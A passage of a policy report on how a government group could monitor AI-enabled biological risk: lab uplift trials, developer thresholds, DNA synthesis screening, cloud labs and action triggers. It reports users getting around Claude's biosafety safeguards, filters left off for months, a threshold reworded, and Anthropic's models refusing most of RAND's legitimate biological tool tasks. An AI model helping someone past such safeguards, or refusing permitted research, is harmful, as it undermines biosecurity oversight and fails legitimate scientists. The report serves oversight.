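None of this proves that laboratory uplift has grown. Models showed weak experimental judgment on TwinLab-Bench, and a model can become much better at analyzing data without becoming more helpful with hands-on laboratory work. The only way to find out whether uplift has grown is to repeat the trial. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, although Reflection said in November that it was in the early stages of running some. Until there are results, officials should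 use the 2025 trial as a baseline and avoid citing it as proof that current models are safe.

### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents, explains that CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop one from start to finish.

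OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar lower threshold, called "High". A model meets it if it could give people with basic relevant training meaningful extra help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied the level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and then to GPT-5 a month later. Both decisions were precautionary, because OpenAI did not have definitive proof that the models could help a novice cause severe harm. A "High" rating therefore means that OpenAI could not rule out the danger, but it is not a measurement of uplift.

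Anthropic's recent determinations all place its leading models between its two thresholds, but with less confidence than before.

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Anthropic's confidence or an outside view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Judged not reached | "A much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Treated as reached | Judged not reached | Less capable overall than, or similar to, Fable 5 |
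| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as reached | Judged not reached | Outside critics agreed, on the public evidence |

In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This matters because the definition of CB-2 has changed. The threshold used to describe a model that assisted moderately resourced teams that had expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new wording requires that a model could functionally substitute for top specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but substituting for an expert is a higher bar than helping a team that has one, and Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic disclosed the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026), but a monitoring group that recorded only "CB-2 not reached" each quarter would miss it.

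Thresholds describe what a model can do without safeguards. The danger to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work, which can change while the model stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. In the same report it raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that the leading developers now base their case for safety on safeguards because they can no longer say their models lack dangerous abilities.

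Safeguards are also hard to score, and a single refusal score is weak evidence about safeguards in general. *Five Things* describes two tests, both released in the summer of 2026, of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests while still answering harmless ones. On SecureBio's test, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about refusals 95 percent of the time and answered 82 percent of the harmless requests. On the other test, which used messier research tasks, the best model's combined score was only 51.5 percent.

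### Outside review and SecureBio

Companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outside checks matter. The critics of the Mythos 5.1 determination agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but worried about how the company reached it. The determination relied on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks, such as the model acting without permission, but had not disclosed any similar check for biology.

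The critics point to SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports as a better arrangement. The reviewer sees all the unpublished evidence behind the company's judgment, can ask follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusions. This access lets the reviewer check whether the results support the company's argument, while an outsider with a redacted report can check only whether the argument is consistent. The review doesn't replace independent testing, because the reviewer relies on experiments that the company chose to run.

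SecureBio knows the subject well, but it has ties to the companies. It helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic uses, according to *SecureBio*, another page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations. It also has an evaluation contract with CAISI and is part of a group that the European Commission chose in 2026, as SecureBio announced, to build tests for the EU's AI law. If the monitoring group relied on SecureBio's tests, SecureBio's review and CAISI's results, it might think it had three independent opinions when all of them came partly from the same people. Each year, the monitoring group should ask specialists who did not build the tests to check at least one important judgment. The national laboratories could supply these specialists.

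### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Design tools need different tests, which check whether their designs work when built. In the clearest demonstration so far, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a California research non-profit, used AI models trained on genomes to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

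A success rate of about one in twenty is low by engineering standards but high enough for a small team, which can discard the failures. The successes show that a model can write an entire genome whose parts work together, which is harder than changing one protein. According to Forkast, Johns Hopkins researchers warned in a commentary in *Science* that the work raises urgent questions about safety and security.

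It remains limited evidence about viruses that infect people, for several reasons:

- The phage was a very small one that scientists have studied for decades, and the team used it as a template. Many human viruses have genomes several times longer.
- Phages grow quickly on harmless bacteria, so researchers can test hundreds of designs cheaply and safely. Testing a human virus requires human or animal cells and strict containment.
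- A phage succeeds if it infects and kills a bacterium in a dish. How far a virus spreads among people also depends on immunity, on how it leaves the body and on how people behave, and no laboratory dish can test all of that.
- The developers of Evo, the family of models used, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the original training data.

The last point results from a choice by the developers, and others might be able to reverse it. Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further on other data. Whether that would work well enough to matter is uncertain, and the monitoring group should ask specialists in secure settings to find out.

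### What surveys of design tools have found

A single experiment covers little of a field with more than a thousand tools. The most systematic survey is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It assessed how useful 57 leading tools might be to someone who wanted to misuse them and how easily people could get them. It put 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. Researchers at Epoch surveyed 375 biological models and found safeguards in only about 3 percent.

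These ratings are based mostly on published descriptions and expert judgment, so a tool can rank high because its purpose sounds dangerous even if its predictions are poor. Still, the surveys are useful because they narrow the list to 13 tools, which a group could examine even if it couldn't examine a thousand.

RAND has also tested how well seven AI agents choose and operate biological software. According to *Five Things*, the leading models picked a suitable tool about 80 percent of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to link several choices into a complete piece of work. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so the test revealed little about their ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 did best, but its successor did badly on GeneBench-Pro, which is a reason not to rank models on any one test.

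General-purpose models are also starting to do the design work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important early step in making a drug, as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that coding agents could write new biological tools, and that safeguards often hindered legitimate researchers. Some of the experts interviewed thought that companies were connecting their models to outside biological tools more slowly than before. A list of design tools therefore also needs to show which agents can run each tool and how well.

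### Why training compute is a poor guide

Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before they finish the model. The 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but even a lower threshold relies on the wrong measure, because compute does not show what a model can do in biology.

Evo 2 took more than 10^24 operations to train, ten times the order's threshold for biological models, but its developers deliberately left the viruses that matter most to people out of its training data. Further training can also add an ability with so little compute that the total barely changes.

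Training compute also measures only the computation used to build a single model. An agent may combine a large general-purpose model with several small tools and then spend hours sorting through thousands of candidate designs. No one could tell from the training figures what the combination can do. The monitoring group can record compute where developers disclose it, but it should not rank tools by it.

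### A workable set of measures

With two or three staff, the group cannot run all these tests itself. It can collect eight measures, most of which already exist, and ask CAISI or the national laboratories to fill the gaps.

| Measure | Source | How often it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' success in a laboratory, with and without AI | Trials like that of Hong and colleagues | Rarely, perhaps once a year if someone pays | Out of date on publication, and few people finish |
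| Novices' accuracy on computer tasks, with and without AI | Studies like that of Zhang and colleagues, and developers' trials | Irregularly, but a repeat every six months is realistic | Does not test hands-on skill |
| Scores on unpublished questions and research tasks | SecureBio, CAISI and newer benchmarks such as *LABBench2* | With each major model | Models reach the top score, or the questions leak |
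| Agents' success in running biological tools through a whole task | A repeat of RAND's test | No fixed schedule, ideally every six months | Refusals and poor set-up hide ability |
| Developers' threshold determinations | System cards and risk reports | With each major model, and every three to six months for Anthropic's risk reports | Companies judge themselves and can reword a threshold |
| Outside reviews of those determinations | SecureBio and other reviewers | Irregularly | Few reviewers, some with ties to the companies |
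| Number of open design tools in the highest-concern category | The RAND Europe index, updated by the group | Yearly, with additions every month | Rests on judgment more than on testing |
| Share of AI designs that work when built | Journals and preprints | Continuously | Scientists often leave failures unpublished |

Every entry should record the exact model, whether its safeguards were on, how much time and computing the testers allowed, and what the comparison group used. Without these details, a rise in scores from one quarter to the next might only mean the testers tried harder. The interagency group should also keep a few tests unchanged for several years, even after better ones appear, and run old and new versions together for a while before dropping the old ones.

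The laboratory trial is the measure most worth funding because nothing else can replace it. Simply repeating the 2025 trial would probably fail in the same way. If about 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by the usual statistical formula, which is about four times the size of the 2025 trial. A cheaper design would keep about 75 people in each group, score every step of the work, and choose tasks that around half of novices can complete without help. It could also include a third group of biology graduates, since the 2025 trial provides little evidence about people who already have some skill.

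## Tracking DNA orders, laboratories and reported misuse

Tests of AI models measure what people could do with them, but they don't show whether anyone is trying to do it. To find out, the monitoring group has to track physical steps such as orders for synthetic DNA and work in laboratories. It also needs to hear from AI companies when they catch someone getting around their biological safeguards.

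### Why the group would watch physical steps

ChinaTalk describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no record with the model's developer, but if that person later orders DNA, the supplier has their name, their delivery address and the sequence they ordered.

Physical evidence also helps interpret the test results. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analyzed transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial and concluded that frequent incorrect advice from the models, as well as a lack of manual skill, hindered novices. Newer models may already give better advice, and changes in what inexperienced people order or attempt could become visible before anyone completes another trial.

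Records of DNA orders can miss attempts to make something dangerous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Someone could also steal a microbe from a freezer.

### The national screening policy

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA. Their length is measured in nucleotides, the individual "letters" of a sequence.

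Screening began as a private practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. The CITI Program notes that the 2024 federal framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy adds outside verification.

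Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants a piece of DNA 300 nucleotides long. Once the policy is in full force, the order will go through these steps:

1. The laboratory chooses a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier", from a public list. The health department keeps the list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies the customer.
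3. The supplier submits the order to a screener, a checking system that NIST has verified. The screener looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
4. If the screener flags the order, it reports the flag directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
5. The supplier keeps the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years.

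These steps apply to every order of 50 or more nucleotides. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 framework had suppliers examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order. Changes are due in October 2026. Ram describes one of them as a shift from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does, so suppliers would have to catch some sequences that look like nothing on a government list. Under the new policy, NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

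The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from an outside company. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. For these machines, the 2024 framework covered only sales, according to NTI.

Violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Officials will phase in the requirements over 340 days, until they take full effect in October 2027.

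AI-designed sequences have challenged screening software, and its developers responded with updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that a system that passes a test today may be unsafe in a year, so someone has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them. The monitoring group could ask NIST how long an update takes to reach every certified supplier. That delay is easier to measure than the danger of any one design, and officials can shorten it.

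### Which screening data the group could use

The policy will create records that nobody has had before in a standard form.

| Record | Who will hold it | What the monitoring group could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of flagged orders and unresolved concerns | Federal authorities such as the FBI | Whether suspicious orders are increasing, and what they involve |
| Results of NIST's red-team tests of screeners and suppliers | NIST | How often a dangerous test order gets through |
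| List of certified suppliers | The health department, which publishes it | Which suppliers have joined the system |
| Screening records and exchanges with customers | Suppliers, for at least eight years | Whether a danger recognized this year was already present in earlier orders |
| Authorization requests from new benchtop machines | Verified screeners | How much synthesis is moving out of commercial suppliers and into laboratories |

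The policy does not appear to provide for sending any of this to the monitoring group. The Congressional Research Service's latest briefing discusses both the July research policy and the November screening policy but describes no exchange of data between them. OSTP should assume that nothing will arrive unless it asks. It could ask the FBI and NIST for a quarterly table, which would not need customer names, showing how many orders were screened, how many were flagged, how many turned out to be harmless and how many are still unexplained.

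The group needs the total number of orders to interpret changes in the number of flags. If flags rise from 1,000 to 2,000 while orders also double, suspicious buying has not become more common. Flags could also rise because NIST added sequences to its list or a supplier installed more sensitive software. The biggest distortion will come in 2027, when many suppliers start reporting in the same format within a few months. An increase that year will mostly reflect the new rules, so the group should treat the first full year after October 2027 as its baseline.

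The group could use outside targets to help judge progress. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of providers of synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 percent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The first target counts companies, so a market could meet it even if a large supplier did not screen. Their plan also calls for enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through. The group could do this by publishing totals and keeping each supplier's test results confidential.

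### The gaps, and what supporters answer

Biosecurity experts have generally welcomed the policy but criticized its limits. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a story in *Science*, quotes Gronvall, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Drew Endy of Stanford University.

The largest gap is that private buyers can still order from any supplier. The policy says officials should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this. Esvelt hopes suppliers will extend screening to all their customers anyway. This is plausible for suppliers that sell to both universities and companies, since they need certification regardless and may find one procedure simpler than two.

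A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, who heads a DNA business, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Supporters of a universal rule reply that the benefits justify the cost. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an analysis focused on the United Kingdom that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Any such ratio depends on how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces that likelihood, and neither is well known. Whatever the true ratio, suppliers that screen still face a competitive disadvantage, which explains why suppliers themselves have asked for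 binding rules and why an open letter of June 2026, published in GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called on Congress to make screening compulsory.

Because of the exemption for private buyers, reports will come mostly from suppliers that take screening seriously. A fall in flagged orders after October 2027 could mean that the policy deterred people or that suspicious buyers moved to companies that don't report. To tell which, the monitoring group would need information about sales outside the system, perhaps from a voluntary survey of suppliers that are not on the list.

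Older benchtop machines are another gap. Gronvall notes that the rules apply to new machines, while many existing ones remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it. The problem will shrink as old machines wear out. In the meantime, manufacturers could give the group estimates of how many they have sold and how many are still in use.

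The policy also gives NIST a heavy workload. The institute has to write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that the money is assured for so much work in so little time, and Esvelt adds that institutions' biosafety officers will have much more to do as well. Endy still defends the policy because he considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but that progress depends on NIST doing the verification. A missed NIST deadline would be one of the earliest signs of trouble, and the monitoring group could notice it without secret data.

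Gronvall also objects that the policy applies only within the United States. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins partly answers this objection by arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. This would work best for large exporters. A small supplier that sells only in its own region would not have this incentive, and its orders would never appear in American reports.

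### Automated and remote laboratories

Some automated laboratories are "cloud laboratories", which carry out experiments from instructions that customers send over the internet. A customer with little hands-on skill could therefore run experiments.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The cost of reaction ingredients per gram of a standard test protein fell about 40 percent, from $698 to $422. The experiment shows that an AI model can improve a well-defined process when it gets rapid feedback from real tests. It is much weaker evidence about unsupervised work, because people still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a protein in a prepared mixture is far simpler than growing a virus.

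The amount of human help that experiments need is one of the best things to track. A laboratory could report how many times per 100 runs a person had to step in, and whether that person fixed a jammed robot or corrected a scientific mistake. If both kinds of intervention became rare across many types of experiment, someone with little skill could get much more done.

Remote laboratories also complicate customer checks. A supplier that sends DNA to a cloud laboratory may know nothing about the client who designed the experiment, even if it knows the laboratory well. Unless the laboratory checks its own clients, that client could be missing from the supplier's records. OSTP could invite the main cloud laboratories to describe how they verify clients, whether anyone reviews an experiment before the robots start, and what they do when an AI agent changes the plan halfway through. The July 2026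 policy includes a duty to stop work that may have become dangerous, but that duty does not bind a private client of a private laboratory.

Ordinary laboratories are harder to observe. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone discovered them by accident. It also reports that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. An unlabelled tube of laboratory-made DNA looks much like any other. Seizure records are a poor measure of smuggling because agents may release dangerous material or hold harmless samples. The monitoring group would learn more if Customs and Border Protection, which polices ports of entry, sent a fixed share of seized samples to a federal laboratory and recorded the results.

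### Anthropic's misuse disclosure

AI companies can see attempts at misuse that never reach a DNA supplier. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its Claude models. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the report, individuals used the models in ways that got around biosafety and biosecurity safeguards, including those that block users in certain parts of the world. Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and said it did not "assert that they intended harm".

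That statement limits what anyone can conclude from the cases. A scientist might evade a regional block to get help with an ordinary project, which would break Anthropic's rules without helping anyone build a weapon. But a scientist could also have bad intentions, and a skilled person could do more with dangerous advice than a novice could. The cases are good evidence that determined users can get past some safeguards, but it is hard to judge from them how many people want to cause harm.

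Company reports of misuse also don't show how common it is. Anthropic could report only the cases it noticed, and a company that looks harder will find more. If another developer reports no cases, its users may misuse its models less, or its monitoring may be worse. The group should ask each company how it searches for misuse before comparing any numbers.

For each case, the group would want to know which safeguard failed, whether the model gave useful help and whether there was any sign of laboratory work. Intent should be a separate entry, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. If officials recorded all five cases simply as "biological misuse", a later reader could mistake them for five attempted attacks.

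### Combining weak signals

RAND argued in August 2026 that signals which look ambiguous on their own can form a pattern when combined. This applies well here because nearly everything a biological attacker might do also has an innocent explanation.

Suppose a supplier asks a new biotechnology company why it wants a flagged DNA sequence, and the company cancels the order without replying. A month later, an AI developer closes an account used by someone at the company who kept trying to bypass a biological safeguard. Meanwhile, a cloud laboratory turns the company away because it will not name the person in charge of its experiments. The project may have lost its funding, the AI user may have been a frustrated researcher, and start-ups are often secretive, so each organization would have good reason to let the matter drop. An investigator who knew all three facts, however, would have good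 reason to follow up.

Nobody can currently track DNA orders, laboratories and reported misuse together. DNA suppliers generally see only their own customers, and *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* treats detecting suspicious orders split across suppliers as a separate problem. The AI Action Plan called for suppliers to share information with each other, but this would still leave out AI companies and laboratories.

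Combining signals can also greatly reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion, provided the signals are independent.

### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose that suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders in a year and that 10 of them are malicious. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that a check catches 90 percent of malicious orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will catch 9 malicious orders and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Although the check sounds accurate, only about one in 1,100 flagged orders will be malicious.

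Now suppose an order counts as suspicious only if two independent checks of this quality both flag it. The chance of catching a malicious order is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the checks catch about 8 of the 10. The chance of wrongly flagging a harmless order is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which leaves about 100 false alarms.

| Rule | Malicious orders caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
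|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Both of two independent checks must flag the order | About 8 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |
| Either of two independent checks may flag it | Almost 10 | About 19,900 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Both must flag it, but the two checks always agree | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that companies can automate most screening, but a highly paid employee has to examine anything close to a match to work out what the sequence is and whether the customer is allowed to have it. At one hour each, 10,000 false alarms would occupy about five people for a year, while 100 would take one person less than three weeks. Cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 100 would also mean missing about one more malicious order. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the orders that only one check flags. A supplier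 could still ask those customers a routine question without involving the police.

If screeners send the FBI every flag, investigators could receive thousands of reports about legitimate research. NIST will standardize the timing and procedures for reports, so OSTP should raise the problem while NIST is still writing the standards.

The last row of the table shows the effect of checks that are not independent. Two programs that compare orders with the same list will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. Even if the second check flags only half of the harmless orders that the first one flagged, 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 100.

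Checks that look different can also raise alarms for the same innocent reason. A vaccine researcher who studies a dangerous virus may order a flagged sequence and also set off an AI company's biological filter, both because of the research topic. Combining these alarms would mostly produce a list of scientists who work on dangerous diseases. It would be better to pair facts with different causes, such as a flagged sequence and a delivery address that does not match the customer's stated employer. The group could test a pairing by counting how often the two alarms occur together in past orders known to be harmless.

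Searching through many signals can also produce false patterns. If 20 independent signals each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless customers, and investigators treat any two flags as a pattern, about 1.7 percent of harmless customers will qualify by chance. Among a million harmless customers, that is nearly 17,000 people, compared with 10,000 for a single check. RAND's argument therefore works best when analysts decide in advance which combinations count. The invented company example looks persuasive partly because it was written with the pattern already in mind.

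### The costs of pooling data

Combining signals requires pooling information that customers gave to separate companies for separate purposes. A DNA sequence can reveal a drug that a company has not yet patented, and a series of orders can reveal how well the drug's development is going. A log of questions to a chatbot may expose even more, including ideas a scientist later abandoned. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists from one another.

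Monitoring would harm scientists in a different way. Even under the stricter rule in the calculation, about 100 innocent customers come under suspicion for every 8 malicious ones. A call from the FBI to a university could damage a career, especially if colleagues hear about the call but never learn that the suspicion was unfounded. Some researchers, including some who would otherwise develop vaccines, might avoid dangerous pathogens altogether. A central database would also attract thieves, because it would hold companies' secrets and a list of people who work with dangerous microbes.

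Most of these drawbacks come from pooling all the data, which the calculation does not require. The second check only needs to run on orders flagged by the first, so about 990,000 of the million orders never have to leave the supplier. An AI company or cloud laboratory could then answer a narrow question about a flagged customer without handing over its files. Cryptographic methods can also let two companies check whether they have flagged the same customer without showing each other their full lists.

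The monitoring group needs very little personal data. The FBI can investigate named people, while the group studies totals and case descriptions with names removed. OSTP could set a deadline for deleting shared information about customers whom investigators have cleared. It could also require anyone who shared a suspicion about a customer to tell the same recipients when that customer is cleared.

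## Deciding when an observation should lead to action

The monitoring group cannot stop an experiment or delay an AI model, so its findings matter only if an agency with that power uses them. Without a prior agreement, officials who receive a worrying result have to decide at the same time whether it is serious and whether they are willing to take on the burden of responding. Anyone who would bear that burden has a reason to call the evidence weak, and early evidence usually is weak, so the easiest decision at every meeting is to wait for more. The group could follow AI closely for years without changing what any agency does.

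### The H5N1 alert of 2023

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) makes the most specific case for agreeing on responses beforehand. Panjabi, a physician who held the post under Biden, bases the case on an alert he received in 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

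Panjabi advised him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person transmission would show that such cases were an emergency. They worked with health officials to get data from nearby emergency rooms and compared it with data from earlier years. The number of cases was not unexpectedly high, so Panjabi said the president did not need to be alerted. He argues that the trigger protected against both dismissing a real emergency and escalating a false one.

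This is one case, told by the person who made the decision, and a false alarm is not evidence that the trigger would have caught a real pandemic. But the trigger was usable because officials knew what event they were looking for, where to find the data, what a normal year looked like and who would decide. They mostly lack a record of what is normal for AI and biology.

Panjabi sees no equivalent agreement for AI. He cites Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks, and observes that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen when they were crossed. He also describes one of the five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which a researcher was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts. A company can ban users and set its own danger thresholds, but neither step commits the government to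 act.

### Testing Panjabi's three triggers

Panjabi proposes three triggers, all concerning the step from computer to laboratory. The first two columns of the table are his, and the others are estimates based on how the evidence would reach officials.

| Trigger | Action he attaches | Who would notice first | How soon | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgment | Independent experts test models before release | AI companies, outside testers or researchers running trials | Days from a company's logs, most of a year from a trial | A person who would have succeeded anyway |
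| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems | DNA suppliers, screeners and automated laboratories | Days, if they screen | A vaccine researcher's order, or an official test of the screening system |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines | Researchers running laboratory trials | About a year | A small trial, or tasks that were too easy |

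Basing triggers for action on what people can do is sensible because their intentions are harder to observe. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that adversaries' intentions remain poorly understood (CGSR, 2026). It found no good explanation for why soldiers and terrorists have almost never used biological agents.

The weakness is that two of the actions are themselves ways to detect the triggers. Testing models before release can show whether they help novices, and watermarking can help identify AI-generated sequences. If the government waited for the triggers before doing either, it might never notice that they had occurred. The government should therefore start both measures now, and the group needs to agree on a separate response to what they reveal.

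The trigger about novices could easily be set off by mistake. In the 2025 laboratory trial, five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the central tasks. If 100 similar people used an AI model that gave no help, six or seven would probably succeed, and some might credit the model. One success should therefore not be enough to set off the trigger. The group could ask for a trial with a comparison group, or for several cases in which a company's logs show the model correcting a mistake that had stopped the user.

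Better plans on paper should not set off this trigger either. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Panjabi serves on the commission. The finding is a good reason to run a laboratory trial, but it does not show that anyone solved an experimental problem.

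DNA suppliers could give the fastest warning. Gammack describes how a supplier that finds a suspicious sequence investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Officials could hear about the order before anyone ships it. But the sequence alone does not reveal whether a person or an AI tool designed it. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a design tool leaves in its output, could show this for some tools. But an attacker could choose a tool without one, so watermarks would mostly identify honest users. Suppliers should report a dangerous order whatever its origin, and the group can use watermarks to estimate how often AI was involved.

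Suppliers also need a shared test for a "sequence of concern", such as the one NIST is to maintain. Without it, the same order could trigger action at one supplier but not at another.

A false alarm about an attack may still be a real warning about an accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who work with dangerous materials at the margins of normal safety rules. Their intent is benign or ambiguous. If a suspicious order comes from such a laboratory, a visit from a biosafety specialist would probably do more good than a criminal investigation.

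The trigger about hands-on experience, by contrast, could come too late because it requires "proof." The 2025 trial suggested that AI helped novices but did not establish a substantial effect. The group should choose a standard of evidence before the next trial's results come out. For example, it might act if there is at least a two-thirds chance that AI doubles novices' success rate at a task most of them fail. Any such figure is a judgment, but choosing it early prevents officials from adjusting it to fit the result.

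Panjabi proposes wider screening as the response to this trigger, but that has partly happened without it. He complained on October 9 that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. Four weeks later, the White House issued its screening policy for federally funded science. Extending the requirement to private buyers is up to Congress, so the group could not promise it as a response. For each trigger, the group needs at least one response that agencies can carry out themselves.

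### What agencies can do now

Federal agencies already have several useful powers. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Action | Who would take it | How quickly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief the president or the national security adviser | OSTP or the National Security Council | Hours | Informs people but changes nothing by itself |
| Commission a test | CAISI or a national laboratory | Days to start, weeks to finish | Developers must agree to supply unreleased models |
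| Ask a company for stronger safeguards | CAISI or the White House | Days | The company can refuse |
| Change the screening standard | NIST | Weeks, plus the time suppliers need to update | Private buyers can go to suppliers that don't screen |
| Change funding rules | OSTP and the funding agencies | Months | Little effect on people who take no federal money |
| Tighten export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security | Months | Little use once a model is public |

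The July 2026 U.S. Government policy on funding requires OSTP to update it "as necessary, at least every 4 years". If a test showed that people with ordinary skills could build dangerous AI-generated designs, OSTP could therefore narrow the exemption for purely computational research well before 2030. The policy also leaves the existing export control regulations in force.

The group should require stronger evidence for more burdensome actions. A briefing or a test takes few resources, so officials can use one to respond to an ambiguous signal without regretting it later. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that excessive regulation could slow American medicine and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse, and it treats both as risks to national security. Restrictions should therefore require stronger evidence than briefings or tests and, where possible, have an end date.

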